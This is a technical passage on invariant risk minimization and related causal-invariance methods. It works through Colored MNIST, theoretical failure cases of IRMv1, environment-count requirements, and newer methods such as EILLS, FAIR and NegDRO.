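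The theorem concerns exact expectations and linear representations. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a similar condition for nonlinear representations but could not, so their evidence for neural networks was experimental.

### The coloured digits

The experiment, known as Colored MNIST, turns MNIST into a task with two classes. Arjovsky and colleagues made each image in three steps:

1. They gave digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
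2. They reversed each label with probability 25%. The result is the target.
3. They coloured the image red for target 1 and green for target 0, but swapped the colour with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

The table shows the probability that the target is 1, given different information about the image and treating the two classes as equally common.

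| Known about the image | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit from 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red digit from 5 to 9 | 92% | 96% | 25% |

Only the digit's shape has the same relation to the target everywhere. A network that relies on colour and is right about 85% of the time in the pooled data is slightly too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. Rescaling its outputs differently in each environment would lower its loss, so IRMv1 penalizes the network.

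Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The colour-blind model is an ERM network trained on greyscale images.

| Model | Average training accuracy | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Colour-blind ERM | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse than guessing on the test images, while IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of the colour-blind model. IRMv1 had no information about which feature was spurious, only the division of the images into two environments.

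The 25% label noise makes colour a better predictor of the target than shape in both training environments. Without it, a network could classify every image correctly by shape, and ERM would be less likely to use colour. The training environments differ only in how strongly colour correlates with the target, and the test environment reverses that correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match the distribution of features within each class across environments could in principle do as well as IRM, because the classes and digit shapes are equally common in all three environments.

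The choice of training settings gave IRMv1 a further advantage. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a λ of about 91,000, applied after 190 warm-up steps. Kamath and colleagues point out that these settings were selected by accuracy in the test environment, which is unavailable in a real application, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. When they repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error than ERM. But the IRMv1 network with the best training objective value did worse on the test images than a constant prediction halfway between the classes.

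Newer variants of IRM, such as the one in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), still start from the 2019 formulation's split between representation and final predictor. Overall, IRM's results against ERM have been disappointing, and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, calls the evidence that IRM is better "limited".

IRM does better when researchers construct the environments to expose a known spurious feature. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, adapted the coloured-digits design to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one version, they inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, then reversed the relation for the test. They trained only a linear final layer on top of a fixed language model. Across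 nine combinations of data set and type of spurious feature, IRMv1's test accuracy was 7 to 58 percentage points higher than ERM's, but its accuracy on texts like those in training was 2 to 12 points lower.

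## Why the guarantees do not carry over to learned representations

Suppose a team trains a neural network on X-rays from several hospitals, adds a penalty that favours invariance, and wants to guarantee the network's accuracy at the next hospital. To borrow the guarantees of invariant causal prediction and anchor regression, the team would need five premises:

1. The causes of the target are among the inputs.
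2. The test rejects the true set of causes, S*, with at most a known probability.
3. The environments disturb every spurious feature.
4. The environments do not change the target's own equation.
5. Future shifts go in the same directions as the training shifts and exceed them by at most a known factor.

An analyst with a table of measured variables can argue for or against each premise of the guarantees. With learned features, some premises fail and others no longer have a clear meaning.

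### Causes that the network has to recover

Since single pixels are not useful candidates for causes, a network would have to recover the causes from the whole image. Bing and colleagues ask whether invariance can lead it to them. In their model, the target depends on latent variables Z, which nobody observes, and the input X is a function of the same variables:

Y = f(Z) + noise;  X = g(Z).

The function g may be nonlinear, but different values of Z never produce the same X, so g⁻¹ recovers Z from X. The ideal network would use g⁻¹ as its representation and f as its final predictor. The data are also ideal, because the environments fix the latent variables at every possible combination of values.

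Even these data do not determine the representation. Take any invertible function Ψ, apply it to the latent variables, and let the final predictor undo it:

(f∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘g⁻¹) = f∘g⁻¹.

The re-mixed model makes the same prediction as the ideal one for every input. The two therefore have equal error in each environment, observed or not, and cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. This problem arises even though the model contains no effects of Y that could mislead the network.

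IRM's practical version uses a linear final predictor, which might seem to rule out most re-mixings. Bing and colleagues prove that it does not rule out enough. Suppose that Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + noise, and consider the features

A = Z₁ + (Z₁ − Z₂)³;  B = Z₂ − (Z₁ − Z₂)³.

A and B sum to Z₁ + Z₂, so a linear predictor with weights of 1 and 1 is still perfect. One can also recover Z₁ and Z₂ from A and B, but each feature is a nonlinear mixture of both causes. A linear final predictor restricts only the one direction in the space of latent variables that the target depends on. Restricting every direction would require about as many targets as latent variables.

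As a result, the output of invariant causal prediction has no equivalent for a network. Whether "the third feature is a cause of the disease" is true depends on an arbitrary choice among equally good representations, so there is no fixed list of true causes against which to count errors.

This doesn't matter for prediction alone, because only the composed function from input to prediction affects the error, as Bing and colleagues point out. They prove that f∘g⁻¹ is the only such function with the lowest worst-case error, at least on inputs that g can produce. A team that wants only predictions can therefore replace the first premise with a weaker one, that the input contains enough information to recover the causes. But the uniqueness result requires environments that set every latent variable to every value, and real data usually come from only a few environments, such as a handful of hospitals.

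### Testing features on the data that shaped them

The coverage theorem concerns a set S* fixed before anyone looks at the data. A learned representation, by contrast, is found by searching the data for features that fit well and look invariant, so testing it on the same data is circular. In the extreme case, the network reproduces every training label, all residuals are zero, and comparing them between hospitals shows no difference, whatever features the network uses.

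Fresh data from the same hospitals would allow a valid test of the finished network, given assumptions about how the target varies with the features, but the coverage theorem still would not apply. Invariant causal prediction intersects the sets it accepts, so wrongly accepting a set can only shrink its answer. There is no comparable way to intersect representations. If the team uses the one network that passed, wrongly accepting it can do harm, and the level of the test does not limit the chance of that mistake.

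IRM itself has no significance level, so it has no principled way to allow for chance differences between environments. Kamath and colleagues show the consequence in a simplified version of the coloured digits. In each of three training environments, the shape does not match the target in 25% of cases, while the colour does not match it in 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. With these exact rates, the rescaling condition behind IRMv1 leads to the predictor that uses only shape. They then changed the rates slightly, as sampling error would, for instance to 24.5% and 10.5% in the first environment. After this change, only the constant zero predictor met the condition exactly. IRMv1 behaved similarly on both versions for small λ, but on the perturbed version it switched abruptly to the zero predictor as λ increased.

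### Penalties that vanish

Large networks cause a further problem, because a good fit to the training data makes the IRMv1 penalty small by itself. For squared error, the derivative in environment e is −2·E_e[(Y − Φ)Φ], where Φ is the prediction, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(E_e[(Y − Φ)Φ])² ≤ E_e[(Y − Φ)²]·E_e[Φ²].

The first factor on the right is the training error, so the penalty reaches zero when the training error does. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves a similar bound for any non-negative loss whose derivative does not change too abruptly. If the training environments are alike and a spurious feature predicts well in all of them, the penalty can be small in training but large at the next hospital. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also shows that spurious features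 can give a low value of the whole IRM objective if they are strongly related to the target. The IRMv1 networks in the original coloured-digits experiment were far from a perfect fit.

A better penalty would not solve the problem for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove this for a simple linear model with labels y = ±1 and inputs

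x = y·(c + θ·s) + noise.

Here c and s are perpendicular directions in a space with more dimensions than there are training cases. The signal along c is stable. The signal along s is spurious because its strength θ can take any value from −1 to 1, depending on the environment. The training data come from two environments, and θ = 1 in the first.

A linear classifier with weights w gives an average score of y·(w·c + θ·w·s). If it relies on s at least as much as on c, some value of θ makes it no better than guessing. Wald and colleagues prove that, for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, every training rule that separates the two classes in the training data by a minimum margin has this problem. With a probability of at least 99%, the classifier it produces has a worst-case error of 50% or more.

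The classifier w = c separates the training cases and ignores s, but the data do not distinguish it from the many other separating classifiers. With so many dimensions, any part of w that is not a combination of training cases is almost certainly unrelated to c and s. A combination that fits all the training cases must give substantial weight to those from the first environment, which contain s.

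In simulations with 800 cases from one environment and 100 from another, IRMv1 and four other methods beat ERM when there were few dimensions. Once there were enough dimensions to fit the training data perfectly, the five methods' advantage shrank, and IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM.

Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the data. They fit a separate classifier for each environment on one half, then use the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. If θ is 1 in one environment and ½ in the other, the classifiers point roughly along c + s and c + ½s. Subtracting half of the first from the second removes the spurious part and leaves ½c. The constraint works because it has to determine only the two weights, from data not used to fit the classifiers.

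Another experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a penalty on differences between backgrounds in the rate of missed positives. When added to ordinary training, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. But the theorem for the two-stage method covers only a single spurious direction.

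### The number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse how many environments IRM needs when there are many spurious directions. In their model, the label y = ±1 has the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the stable features are normal with mean y·μ, and the spurious features are normal with mean y·m_e, where m_e depends on the environment. The input is a function of all these features, which can in principle be recovered from it. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the method and not to small samples.

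When this function is linear, a combination of spurious features can appear invariant in training. Suppose two spurious features have means (2y, y) in one training environment and (y, 2y) in the other, and all noise has variance 1. Their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so the best weight on it is also the same in both. Suppose there is also one stable feature with mean y, and the classes are equally common. The table gives the error rates in training and in a new environment where the spurious means are (y, −3y).

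| Features used | Training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 1.7% | 92% |
| Both | 1.0% | 80% |

All three classifiers satisfy IRM's condition. IRM selects among them by training error, so it would choose either of the last two over the stable one. With a third training environment with means (1, −3), the sum would violate IRM's condition, because its best weight is different there.

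Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a combination exists whenever there are at least as many spurious features as environments and the means m_e are linearly independent. If there are more environments than spurious features, then except in special cases, every useful linear representation that satisfies the condition ignores the spurious features. For 10 stable and 10 spurious features, IRM therefore fails with 10 environments and needs 11, slightly fewer than the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires.

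This may be why two environments are enough for the coloured digits, where colour is the only spurious feature, and for the texts of Grunenwald and colleagues, who deliberately varied a known spurious feature. In X-rays, the spurious features might include the scanner, the exposure, the patient's position and many others that nobody has listed, so a team cannot tell whether data from five hospitals are enough.

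### A nonlinear predictor that only looks invariant

If the input is a nonlinear function of the features and the representation can also be nonlinear, having more environments than spurious features is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves differently far from the training data. They draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the cases. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the final predictor uses the same weights as ERM.

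In high dimensions, the balls can be very tight. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, a typical case lies about 32 units from its mean, and by the bound, a ball of radius 39 misses fewer than 3 cases in 100 trillion. On the training distribution, the predictor therefore differs from the invariant one too rarely for any realistic sample to show it, and its IRMv1 penalty is nearly zero. On the few cases outside the balls, it has the lower error of ERM.

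If the spurious means of a new environment are far enough from all the training means, almost every new case falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. This distance need only be moderately larger than the radius of the balls. If the spurious relation is also reversed strongly enough, the error rate approaches or exceeds 97.5%.

The theorem proves that such predictors exist but does not show that training finds them. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where the training data lie. Still, the construction rules out any general proof that a nearly zero penalty implies invariance elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that a guarantee would be possible if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, but ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

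*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) states the need for coverage as a formal condition. It proves that a predictor that is optimal in every training environment is optimal everywhere if these environments together contain every combination of causal and spurious factors. In the example of cows and camels, this would require photographs of cows on beaches. The paper also stresses that nobody can verify such a condition from a few training environments.

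### Passing IRMv1's check without being invariant

IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data, enough environments and a single spurious feature, because its penalty checks only the effect of rescaling the predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could pass this check and also have a low training error. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in their simplified version of the coloured digits problem.

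The target Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape X₁ equals Y in 90% of cases in every environment. The colour X₂ equals Y in 80% of cases in the first training environment and 75% in the second, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment. Shape therefore predicts Y more accurately than colour in both training environments.

Let a be the prediction when shape and colour both indicate class 1, and b the prediction when the shape indicates class 1 and the colour does not. For the opposite class, the signs are reversed. With squared error, a prediction Φ passes the check if E_e[Φ²] = E_e[ΦY]. Both sides change linearly with the colour's error rate, so a predictor that passes at two different rates passes at all of them. Solving the equations gives two kinds of solution:

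- a = b, with a value of 0 or 0.8. These predictions ignore colour and are truly invariant.
- a + b = 1.25 and a² + b² = 1, so that one value is 0.956 and the other 0.294. These predictions depend on colour.

As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches the solution with the lowest training error, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. The table compares this solution's expected squared errors, calculated from the predictions, with those of ERM and of the exact IRM problem, where the final predictor can be any function.

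| Method | a | b | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1, large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

The gap between a and b measures how much the predictions depend on colour, and it is larger for IRMv1 than for ERM. Increasing the penalty makes the problem worse. The predictor passes because two errors cancel. In the first training environment, when shape and colour agree on class 1, the prediction is 0.956 and the mean of Y is 0.946, so the prediction is too high. When they disagree, the prediction is 0.294 and the mean is 0.385, so it is too low. Rescaling the predictions cannot correct both errors, but a final predictor that treated the two cases separately could.

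Adding more environments in which the colour is wrong in less than 28% of cases would not change the result. Kamath and colleagues found a similar example for the logistic loss, so the problem does not depend on squared error. When they trained neural networks on coloured digits with these rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error. The networks did not reach the exact solution; if they had, IRMv1 would have done worse. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that solving the exact IRM problem minimizes the worst-case risk under certain conditions, but IRMv1 does not solve that problem.

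### Labels that cause the image and labels that describe it

In image data, whether some of the inputs cause Y through a fixed equation depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss two possible sources.

If annotators look at photographs and write down what they see, the image causes the label Y. As long as all environments share the same annotation process, the equation for Y stays fixed, and the distribution of Y given the whole image is the same in every environment. ERM would learn this relation given enough data, a flexible enough network and training images that cover the future ones, so an invariance penalty would add little. If each hospital has its own annotators with their own guidelines, the environment affects Y directly, and even the correct features can fail the invariance test.

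ERM can still go wrong with annotated labels when data are limited, because training then tends to find simple solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which predicting Y from its cause requires weights of about a million, while predicting it from its effect requires weights of about a millionth. If there are fewer cases than inputs, many formulas fit perfectly, and methods that favour small weights predict Y from its effect. Similarly, a large green area is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

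The label can also come from outside the image. For example, a model might predict a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the tumour causes the shadow in the image. Researchers call such problems anticausal, because the model predicts a cause from its effect. The image then contains no parents of Y, so a predictor restricted to the causes of Y would ignore it.

The shadow may still be a reliable sign, but the probability of a tumour given the shadow can change between clinics even if tumours look the same in all of them. Suppose the shadow appears in 80% of patients with a tumour and 10% of those without. At a clinic where half the patients have tumours, a patient with the shadow has an 89% chance of having one. At a clinic where one patient in ten has a tumour, the chance is 47%. Because the prevalence differs, the feature that a doctor would want the network to use fails the invariance condition.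 In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label also generates the features, but its probabilities are the same in every environment, so the stable features satisfy the condition.

Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to be most useful in anticausal problems, because the relation between the whole image and the label is likely to vary in them. But in these problems, a change in how common each class is can make the right features look unstable. The coloured digits dataset avoids this difficulty by design, because both classes are equally common in every environment.

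It is not always obvious whether a problem is causal or anticausal. Bernhard Schölkopf describes recognizing handwritten digits as anticausal, because the writer first thinks of a digit and then produces the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues describe most image classification as causal, because the network imitates a person who reads the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in their model the data fit both directions equally well, so telling them apart requires knowing how the labels were made.

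### Shifts in pixels

Anchor regression's guarantee covers the shifts seen in training, scaled by up to √γ. Such scaling is meaningful for a temperature or a blood value, because adding an amount to the variable has a linear effect on everything it influences. Images do not change linearly with the scene.

Suppose each image is a strip of pixels with one bright dot, and the latent variable is the dot's position. The dot is at pixel 3 in one environment and at pixel 5 in the other, with equally many images from each. The average position is 4, so shifts twice as large would put the dot at pixel 2 or 6. Anchor regression on the pixels with γ = 4 instead protects against shifts that move each environment's average image twice as far from the overall average, in which pixels 3 and 5 both have a brightness of ½. The shifted images have a brightness of 1.5 at one of these pixels and −0.5 at the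 other, which no camera produces, and pixels 2 and 6 remain dark.

When the method is applied to learned features, the re-mixing argument of Bing and colleagues implies that the data do not determine whether a feature is the dot's position or, for example, the cube of that position. Moving the dot from pixel 2 to pixel 3 changes the cube by 19, and moving it from pixel 5 to pixel 6 changes it by 91. A bound on shifts in the position therefore does not correspond to any single bound on shifts in the cube, and γ no longer specifies a definite range of changes in the scene. One can still train a network with the anchor loss, as Londschien did for taxi fares, but the loss no longer equals the worst-case risk over a known set of shifts.

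Large shifts also take the input outside the range of the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that a simple final predictor, such as a linear one, might still work there. Bing and colleagues object that even if the target depends linearly on its causes, the function from pixels to prediction is generally nonlinear, because it has to undo g. Extending that function beyond the training images requires strong assumptions about its shape, just as predicting for thermostat settings outside the observed range did.

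Another example by Kamath and colleagues shows that a predictor can be invariant in all future environments and still predict poorly in some of them. Two features, each with values −1, 0 and 1, both have an invariant relation to the target, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first feature is zero in a third of cases in every environment. The second is zero less often in the training environments, which makes it more informative there, so IRM chooses it. In other environments the second feature is zero more often, in some almost always, and its expected squared error rises towards 1, the error of a constant prediction. The first feature is the safer choice because its error is 0.94 everywhere, but the training data give no reason to prefer it.

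Kamath and colleagues also examine when invariance in training extends to new environments. They describe the environments by a parameter, such as the error rate of the colour, and ask how the distribution of the data changes with it. Invariance may not extend if the distribution is only known to change continuously. In one of their examples, a predictor is invariant in infinitely many environments, covering a quarter of the parameter's range, but not in the rest. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, meaning that its behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere, and the variables have finitely many values, then almost any two environments are enough for exact invariance to extend to all the others. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, their proof needs infinitely many training environments. The distribution in the colour example is analytic by construction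 because a formula defines it in terms of the error rate, but nobody has such a formula for the differences between hospitals.

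## What has been proved for nonlinear and neural methods

A neural network can take as input measured variables, such as gene activities or blood values, or raw pixels, from which it must find the variables itself. Researchers have proved much more about measured variables, because the candidate causes are known in advance, though papers on invariant learning often treat the two cases together. None of the neural methods below offers all three guarantees of the original methods, which are a limit on the chance of naming a false cause, recovery of the causes with unlimited data from suitable environments, and the lowest worst-case risk over a stated class of distributions.

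### A penalty for each variable in the formula

The theory for measured variables starts from a linear method. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, look for a formula whose errors are uncorrelated, in every environment, with each variable that the formula uses. Their method, EILLS, minimizes

Σ_e E_e[(Y − b·X)²] + λ·Σ_j 1{b_j ≠ 0}·Σ_e (E_e[(Y − b·X)·X_j])².

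The factor 1{b_j ≠ 0} is 1 if the formula uses X_j and 0 if it does not. Without it, the penalty would apply to the causal formula, because its errors are correlated with the effects of Y.

The EILLS check is stricter than IRMv1's, in which two nonzero covariances can offset each other. In Kamath and colleagues' example with shape and colour, the prediction errors of the IRMv1 solution have a covariance of 0.016 with shape and −0.031 with colour in the first training environment. EILLS penalizes this solution because it squares each covariance separately.

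The penalty is zero when the least-squares coefficients for the chosen variables are the same in every environment. With a large λ, EILLS therefore picks the formula with the lowest error among those with stable coefficients. A variable is spurious if it is correlated, on average over the environments, with the errors of the causal formula. EILLS picks the causal formula if, for every set of variables that contains a spurious one, the least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments, which can happen with only two environments in total.

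Fan and colleagues give an example in which two different environments are not enough for EILLS to identify the causal formula. Let X₁ and the noise N_Y both have variance ½, let Y = X₁ + N_Y, and let X₂ = sY + N₂, where N₂ has variance 1. The coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is s/(s² + 1). If s is 2 in one environment and ½ in the other, the coefficient is 0.4 in both. The average squared error is ½, the same as for predicting Y from X₁, so EILLS cannot distinguish the two predictors even with unlimited data.

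The required λ depends on how much the spurious relation varies compared with its average strength. If 90% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 60% in the other, a moderate λ is enough. If the shares are 90% and 89%, λ has to be much larger, and the method needs more data.

When a moderate λ is enough and no causal coefficient is too small, the error in the estimated coefficients is of order

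√(p/(nE)) + p/n,

where p is the number of predictors, E the number of environments and n the number of observations in each. With few environments the first term dominates, and it is the usual rate for linear regression on all nE observations. The search for invariance then costs little extra data. If there are more predictors than observations, EILLS needs a further penalty on the number of variables. With a fixed number of environments and s causes, it finds exactly the right set once n is large compared with s·log p divided by the square of the smallest causal coefficient.

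These results also restore a worst-case guarantee. Fan and colleagues consider all distributions in which the mean of Y given its causes stays the same and the predictors and noise have bounded variance. The causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case risk over this class, and the extra worst-case risk of other coefficients shrinks to zero as they approach the causal ones. A bound on the estimation error therefore also bounds this extra risk.

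In a simulation with two environments and 12 predictors, three of them causes, the average squared error of the EILLS coefficients was about 0.1 with 200 observations per environment, while the error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 at every sample size. Invariant causal prediction failed to find the causes even with 1,000 observations, and anchor regression, which is not designed to find them, stayed close to least squares.

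EILLS does not limit the chance of selecting a false cause when the environments are too alike. If nothing disturbs an effect of Y, the method includes that effect whenever it improves the prediction, and gives no warning.

### An adversary that tests the errors

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the idea to neural networks. In their method, FAIR, one network g predicts the target from a subset of the measured variables. For each environment e, a second network f_e, the adversary, tries to predict the errors of g from the same variables. With squared error, FAIR looks for the g that minimizes

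Σ_e E_e[(Y − g)²] + λ·Σ_e max E_e[(Y − g)·f_e − ½f_e²],

where the maximum is over f_e. Let m_e be the mean of Y given the chosen variables in environment e. The best adversary is f_e = m_e − g, and the maximum is then half its mean square. We can also split the squared error of g into the unavoidable error around m_e and the distance from m_e to g. The whole objective becomes

Σ_e E_e[(Y − m_e)²] + (1 + λ/2)·Σ_e E_e[(m_e − g)²].

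The first sum is small if the variables predict well in each environment separately. The second is zero only if one function fits all environments, so λ sets the weight of the penalty when no single function does.

In the earlier model where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, suppose the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in one environment and 2.5 in the other. The table gives the lowest value of the objective for each set of predictors.

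| Predictors | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| X₁ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X₂ | 1.87 | 2.31 | 3.20 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.15 |

On these data, FAIR selects the true cause once λ exceeds about 25, whereas invariant causal prediction selects no variables. If only the variance of X₁ changes, invariant causal prediction selects X₁, but FAIR uses both variables for every λ.

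Gu and colleagues show that, when there are no hidden confounders and no effects cancel, FAIR recovers exactly the parents of Y, any direct effects of Y that the environments leave undisturbed, and the other parents of those effects. A direct effect counts as disturbed if the environments intervene on it or on another direct effect of Y upstream of it. Intervening on every direct effect of Y that has no other direct effect upstream is therefore enough to recover the parents alone, even without interventions on the causes of Y.

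The condition on the environments resembles that of EILLS, with conditional means in place of linear coefficients. If it holds and λ is large enough, then beyond a certain sample size the error in FAIR's estimate of the causal function falls about as fast as that of a network given the right variables. The rate depends on the causal function, not on the spurious relations, which may be much more complicated. For example, if the hardest part of the causal function combines three variables and has bounded second derivatives, the root-mean-square error falls roughly as n^(−2/7), so ten times as much data cuts it about in half.

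FAIR thus extends the recovery guarantee to nonlinear relations, but only part of the guarantee on worst-case risk. In a linear model, accurate coefficients also limit errors far from the training data. FAIR's bound covers the average error over inputs like those in training, so a network that satisfies it can still be wrong on other inputs.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the global optimum. In practice, FAIR replaces the choice of variables with adjustable random switches and trains the networks by gradient steps, which may stop at a poor solution. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* reports a test of FAIR on the light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues. The target was an infrared sensor with five known causes among 11 predictors, and two of the causes had nonlinear effects. With up to ten environments of 1,000 observations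 each, FAIR recovered none of the causes, even after 10,000 training steps, and the researchers suspect that the random switches were the reason.

### What other methods require to be equal

Several newer methods change the quantity that has to match across environments.

| Method | What must match | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| EILLS | Least-squares coefficients | Search over subsets |
| FAIR | Mean of Y given the chosen variables | Training may miss the best solution |
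| NegDRO | Expected squared error | Interventions must be additive |
| Bayesian invariant prediction | Whole distribution of Y given the chosen variables | Search over subsets |
| Mixed-integer method | Least-squares coefficients and squared error | Linear model |

Wang and colleagues proposed NegDRO in 2024. It assumes that all variables follow a linear structural causal model and that the environments only add disturbances to the predictors. In return, it allows hidden confounders. The household example shows why equal errors can be informative. Hours at home are unrecorded, and the variance v of the other influences on the thermostat is 1 in one town and 4 in the other. A slope b has the error

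(6 − b)² + v·(1 − b)² + 1,

so the errors in the two towns differ by 3(1 − b)². They are equal only at b = 1, the thermostat's causal effect.

If the intervention is not additive, equal errors may no longer identify the effect. Suppose people in the second town respond twice as strongly to being at home, so that X = 2H + N₂. If v is still 4, the slopes 1 and 2.67 each give the same error in both towns, and the wrong slope, 2.67, gives the smaller error, 14.9 compared with 26.

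Bayesian invariant prediction, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives each predictor an unknown on–off indicator and computes the probability of each combination given the data. It uses the whole conditional distribution, so it can detect changes that don't affect the mean or variance. An exact calculation must check every subset, and the faster approximation isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. Both this method and NegDRO aim to recover the causes rather than to control errors. According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, both need sufficiently varied environments and may otherwise include false causes.

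The mixed-integer paper, by Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, treats the two aims separately. One of its procedures resembles EILLS but also requires the squared error to be equal across environments. In the example where s is 2 and ½, this requirement rules out predicting from X₂, which has an error of 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. If the condition on the environments holds and the causal coefficients and samples are large enough, the procedure recovers exactly the true causes with probability at least 1 − 7/p.

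The other procedure restores error control. For each variable, it finds the most nearly invariant set that leaves the variable out. If even this set is clearly not invariant, the variable must belong to every invariant set, so it is a cause. The procedure sets the threshold for this decision by simulating the random variation in the data, and it divides α by the number of variables. The chance of naming any false cause is then at most α, even if the environments are too alike to identify all the causes. This guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas the original coverage theorem is exact in finite samples. It also assumes that the list of candidate sets used for the threshold contains every relevant invariant set.

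The choice between the two procedures matters when several sets are invariant. In one example, the parents of Y are X₁ and X₃, and X₂ affects Y only through X₃. The link from X₂ to X₃ is the same in every environment, so {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₃} are both invariant. The testing procedure reports only X₁, which is a parent of Y, but {X₁} is not invariant and so is not a stable basis for prediction. Methods that return a single invariant set usually gave a stable predictor in this example, but they reported false causes more often.

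In the light-tunnel test, the recovery procedure matched or beat EILLS in overall accuracy and selected far fewer false causes. The testing procedure found fewer causes but made fewer mistakes. Both procedures used linear models, although two of the effects were nonlinear.

### Why the search is hard

Most of these methods search over subsets of variables, either explicitly or through a difficult optimization. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the underlying problem is itself computationally hard. The problem is to decide, given the exact covariances in two environments, whether there is a non-empty set of predictors whose least-squares coefficients are the same in both and not all zero.

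Two regressions are enough to check whether a given set is invariant, but finding an invariant set is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof translates each logical formula into a pair of covariance matrices, so that each way of making the formula true corresponds to one invariant set. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore also find ways of making formulas true.

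The problem stays hard even when the EILLS condition holds and the data determine the answer, and even when the analyst wants only reasonably accurate predictions and accepts some wrong variables. In this respect, invariance differs from sparsity. Finding the best small set of predictors in ordinary regression is also hard, but the lasso predicts well under mild conditions without doing that search.

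NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many real data sets may be easier. The mixed-integer method takes advantage of this by computing lower bounds on the objective for whole groups of subsets and discarding any group whose bound is worse than the best solution found so far. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, but if it stops early, it gives a limit on how far the current solution could be from the optimum.

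Additional assumptions can remove the difficulty. If the model is linear and the interventions are additive, the causal coefficients satisfy linear equations. In the household example, the mean of X(Y − bX) is (6 − b) + v(1 − b). Requiring this mean to be the same for v = 1 and v = 4 gives b = 1 without any search. Causal Dantzig, a 2019 method by Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, is based on such equations.

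Gu and colleagues propose another solution for the general linear model. They add a lasso penalty to pooled least squares, with a heavier weight on variables whose inclusion makes the best prediction vary between environments. The user chooses how much computation to use for these weights. A small amount of computation is enough to recover the causal coefficients if the relations among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. With the full amount, the method needs only the assumptions of EILLS, but the computation is again exponential.

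As the penalty grows, the solution moves continuously from least squares to the causal coefficients, and each solution along this path has a worst-case interpretation. Like anchor regression, the method therefore offers compromises between the two, which can be useful when a spurious feature is unreliable but seldom misleading. For example, if 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, a strictly invariant predictor does not use the background, although the background would help wherever more than half of the cows stand on grass.

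### Variables that the network has to find

With images, an invariant relation to the target is not enough to determine the hidden variables, because they can be re-mixed in the way Bing and colleagues described. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover hidden causal variables from raw data, using additional information to rule out some of these re-mixings.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 earlier results follow from one scheme with two requirements. The representation must keep enough information about the input, for example enough to reconstruct it. It must also respect known groupings of the data, in which certain observations share some property of the hidden variables, such as the exact value of some variables, their distribution, or the way they change over time.

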